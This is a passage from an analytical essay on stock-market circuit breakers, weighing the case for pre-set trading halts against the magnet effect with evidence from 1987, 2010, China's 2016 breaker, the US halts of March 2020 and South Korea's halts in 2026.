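The CME also has a check for much faster moves, called velocity logic. According to CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers*, it compares the highest and lowest prices within a very short window and briefly suspends trading if they are too far apart. It does a similar job to the stop logic that paused the E-mini on 6 May 2010.

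## The case for halts written in advance

Hardly any step in these rules needs a decision by a person while prices are falling. The main argument for designing them that way is about reaction time, and it has four premises:

1. A market can fail faster than anyone can find out why.
2. Regulators and exchanges can agree beforehand on a price move that justifies a stop.
3. Once prices have moved that far, stopping is safer than continuing.
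4. A pause brings buyers back.

If all four hold, an exchange should stop trading as soon as the price reaches the trigger, before anyone understands what has happened.

### Whether people are too slow

There is strong evidence that markets can crash faster than anyone can work out why. On 6 May 2010 the bids for Accenture vanished in seven seconds, and the official explanation took 147 days. The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee's *Recommendations Regarding Regulation of Trading in Equity Securities* (2011) argued that an order book can empty and a price can crash on an otherwise ordinary day, simply because orders arrive and disappear so quickly. The committee's eight members, three of whom had led the CFTC or the SEC, wanted regulators to write rules before such events instead of reacting afterwards.

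An official can stop trading without knowing the cause, since anyone who sees a large company's shares selling for a cent can tell that something is wrong. But the official also has to act quickly. In March 2020, staff at the CME took about a minute to stop trading by hand, with a conference call already open. That would have been far too slow to stop the fall in Accenture's shares in the 2010 flash crash.

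A human decision to halt trading would have been fast enough for the market as a whole. The E-mini fell for thirteen minutes on 6 May before it reached its low. *Circuit breakers* (Moser 1990), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, reports that on 13 October 1989 stock-index futures took 24 minutes to reach their first price limit after news that a buyout of the airline company UAL had lost its financing. So reaction time is a good argument for the price bands on single shares, but the market-wide breaker needs a different defence.

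### Choosing a trigger and stopping safely

Moser notes that the term "circuit breaker" comes from electrical engineering, where the setting reflects a decision, made in advance, about how much current a system can carry. Some market halts work on the same principle. In the second half of 1968, the American stock exchanges closed on Wednesdays because their back offices could not keep up with the paperwork, and clerks could count the backlog. Price falls have no such capacity limit, and nothing in the machinery of a market breaks at a fall of 7%. *Circuit breakers and market runs* sets out a model for choosing the trigger but concedes that the right level is often unclear, and American exchanges have changed theirs several times.

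Automatic halts can be justified even with a rough trigger, as long as a mistaken halt does little harm. A false alarm in a single share stops trading for a few minutes, whereas without a halt on 6 May, exchanges had to cancel thousands of trades. That comparison favours halting, although the committee criticised the five-minute pause of 2010. The pause kept a share closed even if buyers returned within seconds, which was especially annoying when one mistaken trade had triggered it.

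Some evidence also suggests that slower selling does less damage. Kyle and Obizhaeva compared several historical crashes with a model that predicts how far a sale of a given size should push prices down. Prices fell somewhat further than predicted in the 2010 flash crash and a 1987 flash crash, perhaps because the selling was too fast. They fell somewhat less than predicted in 1929, when selling was slower. This supports spreading sales over time, which a halt does only if sellers use the pause to reconsider or find buyers.

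Stopping one market is much less safe if a closely related market stays open. When the limit stopped futures trading on 13 October 1989, traders who still wanted to sell turned to shares. Moser's figures show that about 46 million shares changed hands on the NYSE in that half hour, more than three and a half times the day's earlier average. The Dow was down 55 points at the start of the half hour and closed down 190. The UAL news may explain some of the selling, but Moser notes that sell orders worth about $330 million were still waiting in the futures market at the end of the day, which suggests that many traders would have preferred to sell there.

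A halt in futures also freezes the price the clearing house uses to settle each day's gains and losses. If the true price is lower, traders who bet on a rise pay less than they owe until the market reopens. Moser describes this as an interest-free loan from the winners to the losers, and worries that it strains the clearing house more if the losers later default.

### Why buyers might come back

A halt does not make a share more valuable, so it is not obvious why it should attract buyers. The main theory comes from Greenwald and Stein's *Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers* (1991). The *Brady Report* (1988) lists both economists among the staff of the task force that first recommended planned halts.

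In Greenwald and Stein's theory, buyers are investors who think a share is worth more than its current price but do not know what they will actually pay. Each has to send an order without knowing how many others are doing the same, and the more buyers there are, the more each will pay. Greenwald and Stein call this uncertainty transactional risk. It rises sharply during a very large wave of selling, so buyers hold back when sellers need them most.

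An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a share is worth either $38 or $42, with equal odds, and so $40 on average. Some investors need cash and sell 50,000 shares at once. Fifty funds are willing to buy, and each decides how much to buy with a standard rule for cautious investors:

Shares bought = 2,000 × expected profit per share ÷ variance of that profit

The variance is the average squared difference between the actual and expected profit. If every fund knows that it will pay $38, the expected profit is $2. Only the share's value is uncertain, and it could be $2 higher or lower than expected, so the variance is 4. Each fund buys 1,000 shares, and together they buy all 50,000.

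Now suppose that the funds still expect to pay $38, but the price could turn out to be $4 higher or lower. The expected profit is the same, but the variance rises from 4 to 20, so each fund buys only 200 shares and 40,000 shares go unsold. The price has to fall to $30 before the expected profit makes up for the extra risk.

| Doubt about the price a fund will pay | Average price at which the funds buy all 50,000 shares |
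|---|---|
| None | $38.00 |
| $1 either way | $37.50 |
| $4 either way | $30.00 |

The same sale pushes the price down by $10 instead of $2, although nobody has learned anything new about the company.

An investor could avoid part of this risk with a limit order, which sets the highest price the buyer will pay. But Greenwald and Stein argue that neither market orders nor limit orders solve the problem, because a trader has to commit before seeing all the information that would determine how much to buy. If a fund bids $38 and bad news arrives before it can cancel, other people will sell it shares worth $33 for $38.

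When an auction follows a halt, the exchange publishes a likely price while buyers can still change their orders, so they can see roughly what they will pay before they commit. If this reduces the uncertainty in the example from $4 to $1 either way, the funds buy all the shares at $37.50.

A halt might also help by giving investors time to meet margin calls, which are demands for more cash from people who have borrowed to buy shares. *Stock market circuit breakers*, Subrahmanyam's review for the British government, describes how brokers sell the shares of those who do not pay in time, which lowers the price and leads to more margin calls.

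The theory holds in the example because the sellers know nothing that the buyers don't. If they were selling because the company was failing, the funds would not want the shares at $38, and an auction would just reach the lower price sooner. The model also covers a single share, so Lucy Ackert, in the Government Office for Science's *The impact of circuit breakers on market outcomes*, treats it as only suggestive for a market-wide halt. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy notes that models tend to support circuit breakers when some traders know more than others. The case for halts therefore depends partly on an economist's assumptions, and the theory can't show how well halts work in practice.

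Real markets show the behaviour that Greenwald and Stein describe. On the morning of 19 October 1987, stock-index futures seemed to be 10 to 17 points cheaper than the shares in the index. According to the *Brady Report*, most of that gap was an illusion, because many shares had not yet opened and the index still used their closing prices from Friday. The apparent gap discouraged people from buying shares. But the confusion arose because some shares were trading and others were not, so a halt that covers only part of a market can create the uncertainty that halts are meant to remove.

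The advisory committee thought that some traders withdrew in 2010 because they did not know which trades the exchanges would cancel and because there were no clear points at which trading would stop. A buyer who does not know whether a purchase will be canceled has much the same problem as one who does not know its price.

### The five-second pause and the committee's advice

Supporters of halts cite the CME's pause in the E-mini more often than any other evidence from 6 May. CME Group (2010) argued in response to the regulators' final report that the pause had brought in the orders behind the rally "that restored equilibrium in the equity markets that day". It urged regulators to require a similar mechanism in every market, along with uniform price limits for shares and the products based on them. The company had a reason to present its own controls favourably, since the regulators had traced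 the start of the crash to its exchange.

The timing fits CME Group's account, since the price began to rise when trading resumed. But the exchange's stop logic acts only after an extreme fall, and prices often recover from such falls without a pause. The committed buyers behind the recovery may also have been about to buy anyway. Comparing falls of similar size with and without a pause would separate the pause's effect from an ordinary rebound. CME Group's statement doesn't include what prices did after the earlier pauses of autumn 2008.

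The claim about the equity markets goes too far, because many individual shares and ETFs kept collapsing after the pause. One pause on one exchange makes it plausible that five seconds is enough for computers to refill an order book, but it is very weak evidence about a halt of five or fifteen minutes, when people have time to change their minds.

The committee accepted that the pause had worked but doubted that five seconds would be enough if real news had caused the fall. If high-frequency firms in the futures market shut down their programs and waited for senior staff to restart them, as many firms did on 6 May, a series of short pauses would end before people could respond. The committee therefore asked the CFTC and the exchanges to consider a second, longer pause for use when the five-second one failed to attract buyers.

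Its view of the market-wide breaker was the opposite. The committee thought that halts of an hour or more were too long for electronic markets and might add to the uncertainty. Most of its advice on share trading resembles the rules now in force, though the SEC was already considering price bands when the committee wrote:

| Committee's advice in 2011 | Rule now in force |
|---|---|
| Extend pauses to all but the least-traded shares and ETFs | LULD covers nearly every share and ETF |
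| Give traders a short limit state before any pause | Limit state of up to 15 seconds |
| Consider a first market-wide halt as short as ten minutes | 15 minutes |
| Consider allowing that halt as late as 3:30 p.m. | Until 3:25 p.m. |
| Consider the S&P 500 as the trigger | S&P 500 |

### What a halt does for deliberation

Defenders of automatic halts often make three claims about human judgement without separating them. Some say that a halt replaces deliberation, because the computer acts and nobody has to think. Others say that it gives people time to deliberate, which is why the committee worried about pauses too short for anyone but a computer. A halt may also move deliberation earlier, to when people choose the trigger. These claims lead to different designs. Five seconds is enough if nobody needs to think, but a halt meant to give people time to think has to last as long as they need.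 If people do the thinking when they write the rule, the quality of the rule matters more than the length of the halt.

The rules adopted since 2010 mostly set in advance the conditions for stopping trading. The exchanges spent eight years drafting and testing LULD before it became permanent, and they must review the market-wide rules after every halt. Even the automatic five-second pause depends on the CME's earlier decision about how far the price could move.

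A five-minute halt gives a firm time to check whether a price is real, find a faulty program or ask a manager to restart a system, but it is too short for the SEC to explain a crash. Trading can also resume before anyone has found the fault, because the rules let a share reopen once the auction produces a price, even if the program that caused the fall is still running.

### Sparing officials the decision

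The market-wide breaker acts on falls that can take minutes or hours, so the best argument for setting its trigger in advance is that it commits the exchange to a rule. If the head of an exchange could close the market whenever it seemed wise, any decision would cost some traders money, and they would blame that person. Firms with large losses would press for a halt, while firms hoping to buy cheaply would oppose one. With a published numerical trigger, firms have no reason to lobby the exchange, and an official who follows the rule has a good defence afterwards.

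Firms can still lobby while regulators write the rule, but a firm that does not know whether it will be buying or selling in the next crash has less reason to push for a higher or lower trigger. Outsiders can also check whether an exchange followed a published trigger, which is much harder with decisions officials make case by case. In *Why can't I trade?*, Marshall, Rogers and Zechman (2018) studied the halts in individual shares that exchanges call at their own discretion. There were at least five on 97% of trading days between 2012 and 2015, with an average price move of 11%, and the reasoning behind them remained, in a newspaper's word, a "mystery".

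Officials can also adopt a bad rule because it protects them from blame. Moser's history of price limits in American futures markets suggests that exchanges often introduced them to avoid government intervention. The Chicago Board of Trade made its limits permanent in the 1930s, while Congress was considering tighter regulation. Moser argues that the limits introduced after the 1987 crash were not meant to control volatility, since they applied mainly to falls, and that they protected the exchanges from the charge that futures drag down share prices. Subrahmanyam suspects that halts are popular because they reassure the public that its wealth is safe. The popularity of halts with exchanges and regulators is therefore poor evidence that they work, though none of this shows that they fail.

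Commitment also requires officials to keep to the rule when a halt is unpopular. The exchanges changed their triggers within six months of the unnecessary halts of October 1997, but the argument allows changes made after the event. In March 2020 they let the breaker stop the market on four days. Traders knew in advance the exact level at which trading would stop, so anyone afraid of being unable to sell during a halt had a reason to sell before the index got there.

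## Whether halts calm a market or deepen its fall

Opponents of circuit breakers argue that the prospect of a halt gives investors a reason to sell early, because a halt takes away the ability to sell when they value it most. They can accept that markets sometimes break down, and even that a pause does some good once it has started, but they object to its effect in the minutes or hours beforehand. Each early sale moves the index nearer to the trigger, which gives the remaining holders a stronger reason to sell. A fall that might have ended at 5% reaches 7%, and the halt then locks everyone in at the lower price.

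Economists call this pull the magnet effect. The main advantage of publishing a threshold in advance is that it protects officials from lobbying. If the magnet effect is strong, publishing it is also a drawback, because nervous holders can see how little time they have left to sell.

### How the prospect of a halt moves prices

Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, modelled people who must trade for reasons unrelated to a share's value, such as a bill that falls due, and who have two periods in which to do so. When there is no risk of a halt, they split their orders between the two periods, because small orders move the price less than large ones. If a halt might block the second period, they move trades into the first.

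Suppose a fund has to sell 100,000 shares by the end of the day, and each 1,000 shares it sells within half an hour lower the price by one cent. Selling everything at once lowers the price by $1 and costs the fund about $100,000. Selling half, waiting for the price to recover and then selling the rest lowers the price by 50 cents each time and costs only $50,000. But if trading might halt before the second sale, and being stuck with 50,000 shares would cost the fund $3 on each, then splitting the order costs $175,000 with a halt and $50,000 without one. Once the chance of a halt passes 40%, the fund does better to sell everything at once. That doubles the immediate drop in price, which brings the market closer to a halt.

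Subrahmanyam also looked at a halt that covers a main market and a smaller one. Some traders move to the smaller market, so price swings and liquidity both decrease in the main market and increase in the smaller one.

His argument needs people who are forced to trade. Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, needed only people who disagree. Their imaginary market has no panic and no inside information. Two groups of investors see the same news and know each other's opinions, but one is more optimistic about growth. The exchange closes the market if the price falls a set percentage below where it started, and the market stays closed until the end of the period, which one can think of as a day. Any damage must therefore come from the halt itself. It happens in five steps:

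1. In normal trading, optimists borrow from pessimists and hold more shares than their own money would buy.
2. Borrowing is safe only for someone who can sell as the price falls. During a halt nobody can sell, so a borrower could lose more than he owns.
3. When the market closes, optimists therefore hold only as many shares as their own money covers.
4. Somebody has to own the rest, and only the pessimists are left. The price must fall until they are willing.
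5. Optimists know all this beforehand, so they start selling as the trigger approaches. The price falls further and swings more widely, and the trigger becomes easier to reach.

An invented example shows the rough size of the effect, though it assumes much wider disagreement than a normal day would produce. Shares closed at $100 yesterday, and the market will close if they fall to $93. After bad news, optimists would be content to keep all their own money in shares, without borrowing, at $98, and pessimists would at $93. With no breaker, the price is a harmonic average of the two values, slightly lower than an ordinary average, with more weight on the richer group. If the market is about to close, the price is $93.

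| Pessimists' share of all wealth | Price with no breaker | Price as the market closes | Drop caused by the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $93.48 | $93.00 | $0.48 |
| 50% | $95.43 | $93.00 | $2.43 |
| 10% | $97.48 | $93.00 | $4.48 |

In the bottom row, news that would have lowered the price by about 2.5% closes the market. The effect is greatest when there are few pessimists, which surprised Chen and his co-authors. The price would then normally reflect mostly the optimists' view, so it has further to fall when the pessimists' view takes over.

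The magnet effect in the model is the extra chance of reaching the trigger within a given time because the trigger exists. It is negligible when the price is far from the trigger and generally grows as the price gets closer, but shrinks back to zero in the last moments because the price would have reached the trigger anyway. A regulator who uses price falls from a period without breakers to estimate how often a 7% trigger would have halted trading will therefore get too low an answer, and may choose too tight a trigger.

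Chen and colleagues also found benefits. A tighter trigger makes the largest daily price swings rarer and narrows the usual gap between a day's high and low, though it raises the usual level of volatility and makes mid-sized swings more likely. In the version published under the same title (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), a breaker harms investors overall when they trade mainly to share risk, but can help them when they trade mostly on irrational beliefs.

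The main reason to doubt that the 2017 model applies to American rules is the length of its closure. The model's market stays shut until the period ends, which is far more like the 20% trigger, which closes trading for the rest of the day, than the 15-minute halts at 7% and 13%. Price risk grows roughly with the square root of time, so in a very volatile market where shares typically move 6% over a trading day, they typically move about 1.2% in fifteen minutes. An investor who has borrowed heavily would still worry about being unable to trade for fifteen minutes, but much less than about being unable to trade until the next day.

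The model also leaves out the reasons for wanting a halt, such as the doubt about prices that keeps Greenwald and Stein's buyers away. Another reason, from *Circuit breakers and market runs*, is that a halt can contain the share-market equivalent of a bank run, in which each holder sells for fear that others will sell first. So halts can stop one kind of rush to sell while starting another, and theory alone can't show which matters more. Lera, Sornette and Ulmann (2019), in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, derived a magnet effect from a different model and suggested triggering halts at a set level of volatility instead of a set price, which reduced the side effects.

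### China's four days with a circuit breaker

The opponents' best exhibit is China. The CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, lost 45% between June and August 2015. That September the China Securities Regulatory Commission asked for opinions on a market-wide breaker, and on 4 December it announced one. A move of 5% in the index, up or down, would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% would stop it for the rest of the day. The rule took effect on 1 January 2016, and the first trading day was Monday 4 January. The times come from Jian, Zhu and colleagues, in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*:

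| | 4 January 2016 | 7 January 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Index down 5%, trading stops | 1:12 p.m. | 9:42 a.m. |
| Trading due to resume | 1:27 p.m. | 9:57 a.m. |
| Index down 7%, market closes | 1:33 p.m. | 9:58 a.m. |

On the second of those days, people could trade for only about 13 minutes, and the index fell from the first trigger to the second in about one minute. The regulator suspended the rule from 8 January, after four trading days in which the market lost more than a tenth of its value.

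Supporters of halts reply that the Chinese thresholds were badly chosen. They were only two percentage points apart, compared with six between the first and second American triggers. Anyone still holding shares when trading resumed after the 5% halt knew that another small fall would close the market until the next day. The first trigger was also low for a market more volatile than the American one. Hui Chen, who helped develop the model, says in Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, an article for MIT's business school, that China should have set a wider band than the United States for this reason.

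This reply is a good defence of the American thresholds, but it concedes that the magnet effect exists. A second trigger close to the first can make matters worse only if investors sell because they expect a halt. The remaining dispute is about how strong that effect is under a given design. The United States had seen something similar on 27 October 1997, when trading halted twice. A common view afterwards was that the low triggers, the small gap between them and the threat of an early close may have added to the selling once the first halt ended.

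Jian and colleagues looked for the magnet effect in second-by-second records of Chinese stock-index futures between 18 December 2015 and 7 January 2016. As the CSI 300 got closer to a trigger, the next price change was no more likely to be a fall, and ordinary volatility stayed about the same. Sudden price jumps did become more likely, especially downward ones. The increase in jumps remained after the researchers controlled for liquidity, volatility and the latest price changes. They repeated the test on a period without breakers, when the index moved far enough that a breaker would have halted trading. In that period, the distance to the hypothetical trigger made no significant difference to the chance of a jump.

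The control period makes this one of the more careful tests. Jian and colleagues attribute the jumps to traders demanding more immediate sales as a halt approached, while the number of waiting orders hardly changed. But the experiment covers four trading days and four triggers, in a market that was still recovering from a crash. The researchers argue that no major economic news arrived in those days, so the new rule was the main difference from the calm weeks before. The test cannot rule out that investors were more frightened in January than in December for other reasons.

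In *Market impacts of circuit breakers*, Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues (2020) at the European Securities and Markets Authority, the EU's markets regulator, suggest that China's mistake may have been to announce exact thresholds while the market was already under stress. If an exchange keeps its triggers secret, traders can't rush to trade before a known threshold is reached. But the economists note that firms also can't prepare to supply buy orders for a pause they don't expect. They found no clear evidence favouring either secret or published triggers. Outsiders also couldn't check a secret rule as they can a published one.

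### The four halts of March 2020

The first American halts under the current triggers came as COVID-19 spread. The longest account of them is the MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges and FINRA wrote at the SEC's request. It gives these figures for the S&P 500, all relative to the previous close:

| Date | 7% trigger reached | Lowest point of the day | Close |
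|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| Thursday 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| Monday 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12.0% |
| Wednesday 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

Three of the halts came within six minutes of the 9:30 opening. The one on 16 March came one second after the opening, before most S&P 500 shares had completed an opening auction on their own exchange. The night before each of the three, the E-mini had fallen to its overnight limit, then 5%, so nobody could tell from the futures price whether shares would open down 6% or 10%. The price limit had left buyers at the opening with the kind of doubt that halts are supposed to remove.

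After the halt of 9 March, several members of an earlier industry task force questioned stopping the market so soon after the opening. They considered applying the rule only from 9:45, setting a higher trigger for the first fifteen minutes, or letting a 7% fall in futures before the opening count as the first halt. They kept the rule as it was, reasoning that the first minutes of the day are often the most volatile and that next time the bad news might break at 9:29. Traders had also got used to the halts by the fourth one.

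The working group concluded that the halts had worked as intended and seemed to have calmed the market without causing harm. It included exchange staff and advisers from BlackRock, Citadel Securities, Hudson River Trading, Jane Street, Morgan Stanley and Virtu Financial. Its members understood how the halts worked and had the data, but they were also assessing their own system and recommending that the SEC make it permanent, so their evidence deserves close scrutiny.

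Some of the evidence is solid. Every share in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The group also found that about as many shares changed hands in the opening and reopening auctions combined on the three mornings as in ordinary opening auctions in January 2020. This counters the fear that buyers would vanish after a halt, at least in the auctions.

The claim that the halts calmed the market is weaker. The group measured how much quoted prices moved from one second to the next. In most shares, this movement soon fell after each reopening to about the level of the other turbulent days between late February and the start of May. Only ETFs and similar funds came close to the level of January, before the crisis. Yet in its summary of findings, the group reports that volatility after the halts was similar to January's, without mentioning this difference.

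Once trading resumed, many single shares hit their LULD bands and paused again, and in almost all cases more of them paused because the price was rising than because it was falling. That might mean that buyers had returned, or that the reopening auctions had set prices too low. Winkelmann (2025) reports a similar pattern in the E-mini. In his tests, prices after a halt systematically overshot an estimate of the efficient price and settled well away from it, as if the halt itself were further news. His result depends on the accuracy of that estimate, because nobody can observe the efficient price directly.

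### Testing the magnet effect on American data

The working group had reason to look for a magnet effect, because in 2016 a subcommittee of SEC advisers had cited China when it proposed raising the first trigger from 7% back to 10%. In a short test, the group noted that on 11 March 2020 the index fell as much as 6.07% but turned back before 7%. On each of the halt days the index kept falling after the halt, and on 16 March it came within a percentage point of the 13% trigger without reaching it. The group inferred that the market had found its own level, not particularly tied to either trigger, and that 7% and 13% do not act as magnets. A member who had served on the 2016 subcommittee agreed.

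Most of this evidence does not test the magnet effect, which is a claim about the approach to a halt. Once a Level 1 halt has ended, the 7% trigger can't stop trading again that day, so traders have no reason to rush to sell before the index reaches it. Further falls after the halt show only that many investors still wanted to sell. The index's reversals after falls of 6.07% on 11 March and 12.18% on 16 March are more relevant, because a strong magnet effect should have pulled it down the last percentage point to the next trigger. However, these are only two cases. The group drew no conclusion about the 20% trigger, which no market fall has reached since its introduction. In Chen's model, that trigger should have the strongest pull because it closes the market until the next day.

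The exchanges' defences are also hard to reconcile. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy's *Are Circuit Breakers Doing Their Job?*, written shortly after the halts, quotes a March 2020 article in which the NYSE offered as evidence that the halts worked the fact that the market had "stabilized near the 7 percent down trigger" on three of the four days. A year later, the working group argued that prices had shown no particular tendency to cluster around 7%. If the first account is right, opponents can point to prices gathering around the trigger, and if the second is right, the halts steadied prices less than the NYSE believed. The Golub Center thought that the falls had sped up towards the threshold, and concluded from much the same events that the magnet effect was at work.

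Chen and his colleagues made the most systematic attempt to settle the matter. Because halts are so rare, they studied how trading changed as the market neared a trigger, rather than the halts themselves. Using E-mini transactions between 2013 and 2020, they calculated the market's distance from the nearest trigger moment by moment. As that distance shrank, prices swung more and at an increasing rate, large falls became more common than large rises, and trading volume rose above its usual level. All four results match the model.

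But prices also swing more and volume also rises whenever the market falls hard, whether or not a halt is near. Under a fixed threshold, a large fall and a short distance to the trigger are almost the same thing. Separating them requires large falls with no trigger nearby, which Jian and colleagues' control period supplied for China. The American sample begins in April 2013, when the present rules took effect, and contains very little trading close to a trigger. According to the MWCB Working Group, the S&P 500 fell 6% or more on only five days between then and early 2021. All five were between 9 and 18 March 2020, so any findings from the American study about the last percentage point before a halt come from that one fortnight.

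Its American results also differ from the Chinese ones, which showed a rise in price jumps near the trigger but not in ordinary volatility. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because Jian and colleagues removed the jumps before measuring volatility. In both countries prices behaved unusually as they neared the trigger, but only the Chinese test could compare this with a period when no trigger existed.

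### Other studies and what they compare

The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, also studied the halts of March 2020. Its researchers used detailed trade and quote data to compare conditions before and after each halt, both for companies at the bottom of the S&P 500 and for others just outside it. After trading resumed, returns steadied, pressure from sellers eased and prices became more informative. Shortly before the halts, traders held back from aggressive trading, the opposite of the magnet effect. This is better evidence than the working group's because it covers the minutes just before the halts, but in three of the four cases there was hardly any trading before the halt to study. Comparing companies inside and outside the index also doesn't show what would have happened without a halt, because the halts stopped trading in both.

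The federation found that firms that supply liquidity were more reluctant to do so after a market-wide halt than after a pause in a single share, a result that deserves more attention than the press release gave it. The federation's chief executive nevertheless concluded that the American breakers "are designed adequately".

*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* finds more mixed results for the same four days. It uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by an event with the change over the same period in an unaffected group. Immediately after trading resumed, prices swung more and spreads were wider than they would have been without the halts. Trading volume and purchases of the shares that had fallen furthest also rose. The study concludes that the halts eventually helped steady the market, although they made trading conditions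 worse at first.

The study lacks a good comparison group. Every share on every American exchange stopped trading at the same moment, so no American share shows how trading would have gone that morning without a halt. Using other days or other markets for comparison means assuming that, without the halt, New York would have moved in parallel with them during the most volatile two weeks in decades. The results for the first minutes after reopening are the most believable, because they run against what a supporter of halts would hope to find and the time is too short for much else to have affected prices.

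Guillaumie and colleagues, economists at the European regulator, had far more events to study. They used every halt that circuit breakers triggered from April to December 2016 in a sample of 10,000 shares and other instruments on exchanges in the European Union. Volatility was significantly lower after a halt than before it. Spreads were wider, but prices did not seem to adjust to new information any less well.

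Guillaumie and colleagues also studied shares that trade on more than one exchange. When the main exchange halted a share, trading in it collapsed on the others, even though they were often free to continue, as investors waited for the main exchange's auction to produce a price. They call this a "hidden" circuit breaker. In October 1989, by contrast, sellers who could no longer trade index futures in Chicago moved to shares in New York. Those sellers wanted to sell the whole market and had another way to do it, whereas a holder of one European share had only a thinner market for the same share, with no reliable price.

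These were halts in single instruments, mostly unrelated to any general panic, so they are a poor guide to a halt of the whole market. The same limitation applies to *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018), which examined 3,271 brief interruptions on two large European exchanges and found no magnet effect. Trading became slower and less aggressive as the trigger approached. A trader who will have to wait only a few minutes for an auction has little reason to rush to trade before the halt. Together with the Chinese evidence, this result suggests that the length of the closure largely determines whether a halt calms a market or deepens its fall, as the theories imply.

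### Why four halts prove little

Comparing conditions before and after a halt can't by itself establish that the halt helped, because a breaker stops trading at one of the worst moments of the day, and conditions usually improve after such a moment with or without a halt. In the same way, a die that has just landed on six will show a lower number on the next throw five times out of six, whether or not someone blows on it. Crediting the halt with the improvement requires knowing how quickly prices settle after a 7% fall without one. The European study, with thousands of events, could in principle look for similar falls that just missed a trigger, but the American studies had too few events to do this.

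The four American halts were also hardly independent events, since they took place within ten days, in the same crisis, while governments were closing parts of the economy and the Federal Reserve was intervening. On 13 March, the day after the second halt, the index rose 9.3%. On 17 March, the day after the third, it rose 6%, helped by a new Federal Reserve lending facility and talk of direct payments to households. Nobody can separate the effect of a fifteen-minute halt from that of such large announcements. Traders also learned from each halt, so they were better prepared for the fourth than for the first.

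The halt of 18 March is the most useful of the four, because the market had been open for more than three hours and had been falling since about 10:45. In the five minutes from 12:50, the number of shares offered and bid for at the best prices was about the same as in January for most groups of securities. This does not test the magnet effect, because in China the waiting orders also did not change much before a halt, while demand for immediate sales rose.

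A better test could compare how quickly the S&P 500 went from a 5% to a 7% loss on days with and without a trigger in place. The working group counted 16 days since 1962 on which the index fell at least 7% below its previous close at some point, twelve before the present rules and four in March 2020. These samples are small, and trading in 1987 or 2008 was very different from trading in 2020. Chen told Vereckey that he saw no obvious signs of a malfunction as the market neared its triggers in March 2020, and thought it would probably have been fine without halts. He may be right, and the evidence now available could not prove him wrong.

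The Golub Center still supports keeping the breakers, for reasons that don't depend on their effect on prices. A short halt gives computers time to process trades. In futures, it also gives the clearing house time to check that its members can pay and to ask them for more cash. The Center argues that if traders suspect their orders aren't being carried out properly, mistrust adds to the panic. This seems the safest argument for a supporter to make, though it justifies a halt long enough for the systems to catch up and doesn't by itself explain why trading should stop at a 7% fall.

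### Halts and near misses since then

The American market-wide circuit breaker has not halted trading since March 2020. In April 2025, after the announcement of new American tariffs, the S&P 500 fell about 6% in one day, short of the 7% that triggers a halt. This was the most informative near miss since 11 March 2020, and both days are mild evidence against a strong magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell as a halt approaches.

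The falls of November 2026 stayed well short of the first trigger. The first week of the month was the S&P 500's worst since the tariff sell-off (Ehsan, 2026, *The S&P 500 Just Had Its Worst Week*). On 20 November the index fell 3.7% (Troise and Veiga, 2026, *S&P 500 drops 3.7% as Nasdaq turns negative for 2026*), just over half the distance to the first trigger. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, lost about 14% that day (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Wall Street suffers historic losses as Dow, S&P 500 plunge into correction*). In Chen's model the pull of a trigger that far away would be negligible, so the day is not evidence for or against the magnet effect.

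South Korea has had far more halts. Its rule has three triggers, at falls of 8%, 15% and 20% in either of its two main indexes, the KOSPI for larger companies and the KOSDAQ for smaller ones. According to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026), the index must stay below the first level for more than a minute. The first two levels stop trading for 20 minutes and add a ten-minute auction, and the third closes the market for the day. Korea also still has a sidecar, similar to the NYSE's old one, which suspends computerised program trading for five minutes if futures on the KOSPI 200 index fall 5% and stay there for a minute.

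By 6 November 2026 the Korea Exchange had used its circuit breaker ten times that year, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). The halt that day began at 9:03 a.m. Six of the ten halts, all in the KOSPI, show how varied the circumstances were:

| Date in 2026 | Time of halt | What reporters blamed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 June | Shortly after the opening | Fall in chip shares on Wall Street, strong American jobs figures |
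| 26 June | About 12:10 p.m. | Investors cashing in gains on large technology shares |
| 13 July | About 1:28 p.m. | Strikes between the United States and Iran |
| 28 July | About 10:14 a.m. | Doubts about spending on AI, or Middle East tension and oil prices |
| 29 July | 12:31 p.m. | Doubts about spending on AI |
| 6 November | 9:03 a.m. | Fear that the American midterm results would slow the building of data centres |

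The June entries come from two 2026 Korea Times reports, *KRX issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* and *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall*. The newspaper reused the second headline for its reports on 13, 28 and 29 July. Xinhua gave the alternative explanation about the Middle East for 28 July.

Opponents of halts seem to have the stronger argument here. They can say that a trigger which stops the market ten times in about ten months is too tight, as Chen said of China's. Supporters could answer that the second Korean trigger is seven percentage points beyond the first, so a halt at 8% doesn't leave investors one small slide away from the next, as China's first halt did. But on 28 July the KOSPI opened 5.26% down, and the two giant chipmakers, Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, soon led it past 8%. The exchange then stopped trading in every other company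 on the KOSPI too, and did the same the next day. If investors now expect a halt whenever chip shares slump, they have as good a reason to sell early as the investors in the theories.

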